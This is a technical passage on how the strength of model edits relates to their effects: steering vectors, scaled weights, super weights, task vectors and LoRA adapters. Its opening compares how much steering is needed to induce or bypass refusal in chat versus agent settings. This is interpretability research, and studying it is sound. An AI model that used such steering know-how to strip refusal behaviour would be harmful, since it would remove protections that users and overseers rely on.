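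Pinto proposes comparing the midpoints of the fitted curves instead:

| Model and direction | Midpoint in chat | Midpoint in agent | Agent ÷ chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, induce | 4.84 | 5.85 | 1.21 |
| OLMo-2-7B, bypass | 17.9 | 12.4 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, bypass | 17.0 | 6.2 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, induce | 33.0 | 20.6 | 0.63 |
| Gemma-3-12B, induce | 2,320 | 1,434 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, induce | 17.8 | 17.5 | 0.99 |

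Four of the six runs needed clearly less steering in the agent. Llama-3.1-8B needed more, although that difference is no longer reliable when Pinto leaves out the highest doses. Dose units differ between models, so only the ratios, not the midpoints, can be compared across models. The direction of each shift is more reliable than its size, which varied up to threefold depending on the type of curve fitted.

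The theory of steering strength gives one reason for potency to vary with context. In the simplified model, the target concept's probability approaches 1 from every starting point, so efficacy is the same in every context, but the dose needed can differ. If the log-odds rise at the same steady rate, reaching a probability of one half takes twice the dose when they start at −4 as when they start at −2.

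The fitted plateaus in the chat and agent settings agreed to within 0.013. Pinto doesn't conclude that efficacy was equal, because refusal is a yes-or-no measure and steering can push it to its floor or ceiling in both settings. In the OLMo-2-7B bypass run, the plateaus were identical, but the amount of refusal that steering could remove differed by 0.18 between the settings.

Breakdown can also create a false midpoint. When Pinto steered OLMo-2-7B, acting as an agent, towards refusal, the response rose to 0.995 at a dose of 30 and fell to about zero at 43 as the output became incoherent. The fitted curve put the midpoint at 37, where the response was already falling, so the agent seemed to need a dose 20 units higher than chat did. Measured by where the response first reached one half, it needed about 3.6 units less. Pinto excluded this run, but the remaining runs have missing data because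 the fits leave out incoherent answers. At one dose in the OLMo-2-7B bypass run, only 8 of 200 prompts still had a usable answer in both settings.

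## Weight edits scaled up and down

A steering vector makes the same change to the residual stream at every token, while the change from a weight edit varies with the edited component's input at each token. The results on partial ablation apply directly to weight edits that only scale a component's output, but not to edits that act before a nonlinear function.

### Which weights scale the output

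Multiplying the output weights of a head or neuron by a factor *c* multiplies its output by *c* on every token. Suppose a neuron has output weights (2, −1) and an activation of 0.5 on one token and 4 on another. It adds (1, −0.5) to the stream on the first token and (8, −4) on the second. Halving the weights changes these to (0.5, −0.25) and (4, −2), just as a half-strength zero ablation would. The dose is half the neuron's output on both tokens, but its absolute length is eight times as large on the second.

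Llama and most other recent models use gated neurons, which compute two weighted sums of the stream, a *gate* sum *g* and an *up* sum *u*. In Llama the neuron's activation is SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e⁻ᵍ). Scaling the up weights scales the activation exactly, but scaling the gate weights doesn't:

| Edit | Activation when g = 1, u = 3 | Activation when g = −1, u = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.19 | −0.81 |
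| Up weights doubled | 4.39 | −1.61 |
| Gate weights doubled | 5.28 | −0.72 |

Doubling the gate weights multiplies the activation by 2.4 on the first token but shrinks it by 11% on the second.

Scaling a head's query weights or its key weights multiplies all its attention scores by the same factor (ignoring bias terms), which is equivalent to changing the temperature of the softmax. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, the attention weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Doubling the query weights changes them to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and large factors saturate the softmax, putting nearly all the weight on the first token. Setting the query weights to zero gives each of the three tokens a weight of one third, so this edit doesn't ablate the head, which still writes to the residual stream. Scaling queries and keys together by *c* multiplies the scores by *c*². In models that normalise queries and keys before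 comparing them, such as Qwen3, scaling either set of weights has practically no effect.

### One multiplier for each activation

Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, tested whether changing only the sizes of existing activations could flip a model's answer. They replaced each chosen activation *h* with

h(1 + βα)

where α is a learned number for one layer, token position and type of output, and β is a dose shared by all of them. The dose is therefore relative to each activation's own size. If α is 0.2, the activation has 1.2 times its normal size at β = 1 and 0.8 times at β = −1. A multiplier that applies at only one position is not equivalent to a weight edit.

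They trained the multipliers so that the model would rank the right answer above the wrong one at β = 1 and below it at β = −1, with penalties for changing other tokens' probabilities and for using many multipliers. The tasks were IOI and questions with a false premise, such as "The capital of Germany is Paris. Q: What is the capital of Germany?" On a 19-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, the method needed 912 multipliers, one per layer and position. A steering vector at each of those places would have needed about 1.46 million numbers in total.

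In an indirect object identification (IOI) example, the logits of the two names crossed between β = −1 and β = 1. So components can affect the answer at strengths other than fully present and fully absent, and turning them up can have the opposite effect to turning them down. But the training objective rewards only the correct ordering, by a margin, at the two ends, so it doesn't encourage a linear change between them.

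On held-out capital-city prompts in GPT-2 small, with one choice of training settings, scaling alone left the model short of the required answers by an average of 1.57 logits (summed over the two directions), compared with 0.12 for steering vectors. Over a wider range of settings, the two methods were about equally good at flipping answers without disturbing other tokens.

Stoehr and colleagues also used scores from activation patching and attribution patching as the α values for one prompt, then varied β. Both sets of scores flipped the answer and also worked on a test prompt about another country. Researchers can therefore use scores from full patches to choose which activations to turn up or down, but they still have to find a suitable β.

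The IOI example scales the whole residual stream, so equal steps in β don't change the dose equally. Because of normalisation, multiplying the stream by *c* at one position is equivalent to multiplying all later layers' outputs at that position by 1/*c*. Doubling the stream halves the relative size of those outputs, but going from double to triple reduces it only from a half to a third.

### A single parameter from zero to three times its size

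In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) scaled single weights. They found that some models have one to six *super weights*, single parameters whose removal ruins the model. Llama-7B has one, among the output weights of an early MLP layer. Setting it to zero lowered average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 70.1% to 35.1%, close to chance. Removing the 7,000 largest other weights lowered it only to 69.2%.

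"The Super Weight in Large Language Models" reports the effect of multiplying the super weights by factors from 0 to 3. The best factor raised average accuracy by 0.39 percentage points in Llama-7B and by 0.04 to 0.10 points in Llama-13B, Llama-30B and Mistral-7B. The best factor was chosen using the same average accuracy that the paper reports, so selection could account for some of these gains.

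Accuracy doesn't change in proportion to the weight. A straight line through the Llama-7B scores at factors 0 and 1 would predict 105% accuracy at factor 2. But accuracy is a poor test of linearity because it has a floor at chance and changes only when an answer switches between right and wrong. The logits could therefore change steadily while accuracy stays flat.

The super weight multiplies a neuron's activation to produce one exceptionally large number in the residual stream, the *super activation*. This step is linear. Removing the weight shrinks the super activation by 75%, so scaling the weight by *c* should make it 0.25 + 0.75*c* times its normal size, or 2.5 times at *c* = 3. If the logits respond nonlinearly, the nonlinearity must come from later in the network.

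Yu and colleagues also removed the super weight and restored the super activation, and estimated that this recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy. The estimate is probably too high. Two of the seven scores after restoration equal the intact model's to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error because perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) on WikiText was still 721, compared with 5.67 originally. On the other five benchmarks, the recovery was about 31%. Most of the super weight's effect therefore seems to come through something other than this activation, so the weight and the activation may have different dose-response curves.

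### Fine-tuning updates as a dose

Fine-tuning changes many weights at once. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, defined a *task vector* τ as the fine-tuned weights minus the original ones, and edited models by setting

θ_new = θ + λτ

Adding the fine-tuning update τ to the original model's weights at scale λ = 1 gives the fine-tuned model, and subtracting τ makes the original model worse at the task. Because λ measures the dose relative to the fine-tuning update, the same λ may change one matrix by a large share of its size and hardly change another.

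The experimenters subtracted task vectors from CLIP, a family of image classifiers that match pictures to written labels. They tried coefficients up to 1 in steps of 0.05 and kept the largest that preserved at least 95% of CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet, the control task. The table gives results for the largest model, ViT-L/14, with target accuracy averaged over eight tasks.

| Model | Target accuracy | Control accuracy |
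|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.8% | 75.5% |
| Fine-tuned on the target | 94.0% | 72.6% |
| Task vector subtracted | 19.0% | 72.9% |
| Random vector of matched size | 60.9% | 72.9% |

The task vector and the random vector lowered control accuracy equally, but the task vector lowered target accuracy by 46 points and the random vector by 4. As the coefficient rose, target accuracy at first fell faster than control accuracy. The 95% rule limits the coefficient based on how much control accuracy falls, so the reported results stop before that drop becomes severe.

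On three tasks with ten possible answers, subtraction lowered accuracy to between 2.7% and 7.3%, below the 10% or so expected from guessing. Subtraction must therefore have made the edited model favour wrong answers rather than only erasing the task, much as a neuron pushes towards the wrong answer after its dose crosses zero.

A bounded measure can also make the effects of adding and subtracting an edit look unequal. Fine-tuning GPT-2 large on toxic comments raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%, while subtracting the task vector lowered it to 0.8%. The rise is 13 times the fall, but the share could fall by at most 4.8 points, so the difference is not evidence that the logits respond nonlinearly.

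When Ilharco and colleagues added several task vectors to a model, coefficients between 0.3 and 0.5 were often close to the best. Adding all eight vectors produced a model with, on average, 91.2% of the accuracy of the separate fine-tuned models. A fraction of each update can therefore provide much of its benefit, although larger coefficients may do worse only because the tasks interfere with each other. Later work often tunes a separate coefficient for each task, according to the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026).

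### Does the slope predict the fine-tuned model?

One explanation for task arithmetic was that fine-tuning moves the weights so little that the outputs respond linearly. If so, averaging two models' weights should give the same outputs as averaging their logits. Ilharco and colleagues compared the two methods on pairs of fine-tuned models, and the methods' accuracies had a correlation of 0.99.

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, tested the explanation more directly. They replaced each CLIP network with its linear approximation at the original weights:

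f_lin(x; θ + τ) = f(x; θ) + τ · ∇f(x; θ)

This approximation is the weight version of attribution patching. If fine-tuning stayed in the linear range, the approximation would be as accurate as the real fine-tuned network. For single tasks, it was much less accurate at every model size. The table shows average accuracy after adding the vectors for all eight tasks, using the best coefficient for each method. The last column shows the approximation's gain over the original model as a share of the real network's gain.

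| Model | Original | Real network | Linear approximation | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 48.4% | 71.4% | 57.1% | 38% |
| ViT-B/16 | 55.2% | 75.5% | 65.0% | 48% |
| ViT-L/14 | 64.4% | 85.1% | 75.2% | 52% |

The initial slope misses about half or more of the improvement. This is stronger evidence than the correlation of 0.99, because a weight average and a logit average can both be accurate while having different logits. But the test doesn't show where the response stops being linear. The slope might predict the effect of a tenth of the update well and fail only near the full update. Comparing logits at several coefficients would settle this.

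Subtracting the task vector made the linear approximation forget the target task more than the real network did. With ViT-L/14, target accuracy fell to 12.1% in the approximation and 18.0% in the real network, at similar control accuracy. The initial slope is therefore enough to damage a task substantially, but not to reach the full benefit of fine-tuning.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues concluded that task arithmetic needs a different property, *weight disentanglement*, in which each task vector changes the outputs only on its own task's inputs. This is a form of additivity, and they point out that it doesn't require a linear response to any single vector. They measured how often adding a second task vector changed a prediction on the first task. In ViT-B/32, this was rare for small coefficients and became common when both coefficients were above 1, so interference between tasks is one of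 the first problems to appear at large doses.

Fine-tuning a linear approximation of the network, rather than approximating the network after fine-tuning, makes the response linear by design. The logits are then exactly affine in the coefficient that scales the update, so half the update gives half the change in every logit. For ViT-L/14, this raised accuracy on the eight combined tasks from 85.1% to 88.5%. In language models, *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a milder method, a penalty that keeps the weights close to their original values during training. It notes that ordinary fine-tuning does not always stay close to linear.

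### Adapters and single-layer edits

*Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) fine-tunes a model with fewer trainable parameters by learning the update to a weight matrix as the product of two narrow matrices, ΔW = BA. Multiplying BA by *m* scales the update by *m*, but multiplying both B and A by *m* scales it by *m*².

*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing proportionality directly. It scales LoRA updates, ordinary updates to an MLP layer's output matrix, and steering vectors by the same factor *m*, at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and layer 14 of Qwen2.5-7B. As in task arithmetic, the dose is a multiple of the trained update, not a fraction of a component's own output.

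*Preference* is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two answers to the same question, one expressing a concept and the other its opposite. It is the counterpart of a logit difference for whole answers. All three kinds of edit gave similar curves, in which preference rose roughly in a straight line for small *m*, then bent, and finally levelled off. Bigelow and colleagues found linear log-odds for steering vectors, and this result extends their finding to weight edits.

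The second measure, *utility*, is the log-odds that the model gives either of the two answers instead of anything else. It peaked near m = 0 and fell as the edit grew in either direction, while preference was still rising. The measure is strict, because utility also falls when an edit makes the model more likely to phrase a good answer differently, even though the output is still coherent.

Xu and colleagues explain the bend by supposing that large edits push activations away from the values the network can process. They fitted preference with

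(αm + β) · D(m) + b, where D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)²/L)⁻ᵖ

and D(m) represents the loss of validity, with separate values of m₀, L and *p* for positive and negative doses. The fits had an R² of at least 0.97 for ordinary weight updates and between 0.83 and 0.99 for LoRA. With nine adjustable numbers per curve, a good fit is weak evidence for the explanation.

Normalisation could produce the same curve. With m₀ and β at zero and p = ½, the formula becomes αm/√(1 + m²/L) + b, which has the same form as the earlier example of a vector added at right angles to the stream. Preference reaches a lasting plateau only at p = ½; it eventually returns to *b* for larger *p* and keeps growing for smaller *p*. Gemma-2 normalises each MLP layer's output before adding it to the stream, so the effect of scaling an edit to that layer's output matrix levels off before it reaches any later layer. Repeating the sweep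 with the normalisation scales fixed at their unedited values would help separate the two explanations.

None of these studies fits a slope to the effect of small weight edits on a logit difference and then checks whether it predicts the effect of larger edits. The straight region in the preference curves makes this test worth running. The overall fit doesn't replace it, because its slope depends partly on the bent part of the curve.

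Other sweeps of LoRA updates measure task performance. *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1* (2026) rescaled 24 finished updates to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 times their trained size. For each update, the experimenters chose the largest scale for which a cautious estimate of the regression rate was at most 10% at that scale and every smaller one. They chose full size for 17 updates, 0.75 for six and 0.5 for one. This improved performance by 8.00 points on average, only 0.38 points more than using 0.75 for all 24.

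The average chosen scale was about 0.92. If the gains were proportional to the scale, using 0.75 throughout would have given about 6.5 points, but it gave 7.6. This suggests that the benefit flattens before the full dose. However, the difference between using the chosen scales and using 0.75 throughout could easily be noise (95% interval from −0.17 to 0.86), and the chosen scales depended on how each update performed.

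An adapter's effect can also vary erratically with strength when it is used on a model it was not trained for. *DART* (2026) describes video adapters reused on a faster version of the original model. The score for retained adapter function was 0.07 at a quarter of full strength, 0.00 at half, 0.12 at three-quarters and −0.46 at full strength. Average output quality stayed between 0.89 and 0.90 at all four strengths, so it would not have revealed the problem.

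### Why edits to many layers and tokens compound

Even without softmaxes or normalisation, editing several weight matrices at once can bend the response. When an input passes through two edited matrices, the result contains

(W₂ + tΔW₂)(W₁ + tΔW₁) = W₂W₁ + t(ΔW₂W₁ + W₂ΔW₁) + t²ΔW₂ΔW₁

The last term is the second edit acting on the change made by the first, and it grows as the square of the dose. A task vector that changes both the value and output matrices of an attention head produces such a term within that head.

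Editing more layers adds higher powers of t. For example, suppose each of six edited layers multiplies a quantity by 1 + 0.1t. The total change is 1.1⁶ − 1 = 0.77 at t = 1 and 1.3⁶ − 1 = 3.83 at t = 3, so tripling the dose makes the change about five times as large. If one layer made the whole change of 0.77, tripling the dose would triple it to 2.31.

Acting on every token has a similar effect on attention. A patch at one position can change the query there, but the keys at earlier positions keep their values, so each score with an earlier token is linear in the change to the query. A weight edit changes both:

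(q + tΔq) · (k + tΔk) = q·k + t(Δq·k + q·Δk) + t²Δq·Δk

Even if the query and key each change linearly with the size of the edit, their attention score doesn't, and the softmax adds another nonlinearity. In a long answer, each new token also depends on the tokens the edited model has already generated, so an early change in wording can alter everything after it.

Ekin, Choi and Jie (2026), in *LARA*, compared an edit at several layers with an edit at one. Their adapters leave the weights alone and add a learned linear function of the normalised stream to the stream, at every token. They trained one version with adapters at six layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B and another with an adapter at one layer, both on computer code. They then scaled the trained adapters from 0 to 3 times their normal strength. (They argue that LoRA doesn't offer this kind of control, but the LoRA sweeps above show that it does.)

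The table gives the measured perplexity and its logarithm, the average loss. The parabola columns give the loss predicted by a parabola that has its minimum at the trained strength and matches the measurements at 0 and 1.

| Strength | Six layers: perplexity | Loss | Parabola | One layer: perplexity | Loss | Parabola |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.34 | 1.68 | 1.68 | 5.34 | 1.68 | 1.68 |
| 0.5 | 2.01 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 2.34 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
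| 1 | 1.71 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 1.96 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 2.49 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 2.12 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 7.31 | 1.99 | 1.68 | 2.72 | 1.00 | 1.68 |
| 3 | 219.37 | 5.39 | 5.09 | 5.51 | 1.71 | 4.68 |

At half strength, the edit gives 86% of the full reduction in loss with six layers and 82% with one, whereas a proportional response would give 50%. Most of this difference comes from using loss as the measure, because a trained model's loss is flat at its minimum. If the loss curve were a parabola, half strength would already give 75%.

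Ekin and colleagues say they can't fully explain why the six-layer version breaks down so abruptly, with a perplexity of 219 at triple strength. Perplexity makes the breakdown look more sudden because it is the exponential of the loss. The loss stays within about 0.3 of the parabola throughout.

The one-layer and six-layer versions still differ. Once a model is confidently wrong, its loss grows only in proportion to the error in its logits, so if the logits respond linearly to scaling, the loss should eventually fall below the parabola. The one-layer loss does, but the six-layer loss is above the parabola from a scale of 1.5 onwards, which suggests that the change in its logits accelerates, as expected if the adapters compound. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the one-layer version also has a sixth as many parameters and achieves a smaller improvement. One could measure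 the compounding directly by scaling the six trained adapters one at a time and comparing the sum of their separate effects on the logits with the effect of scaling them together.
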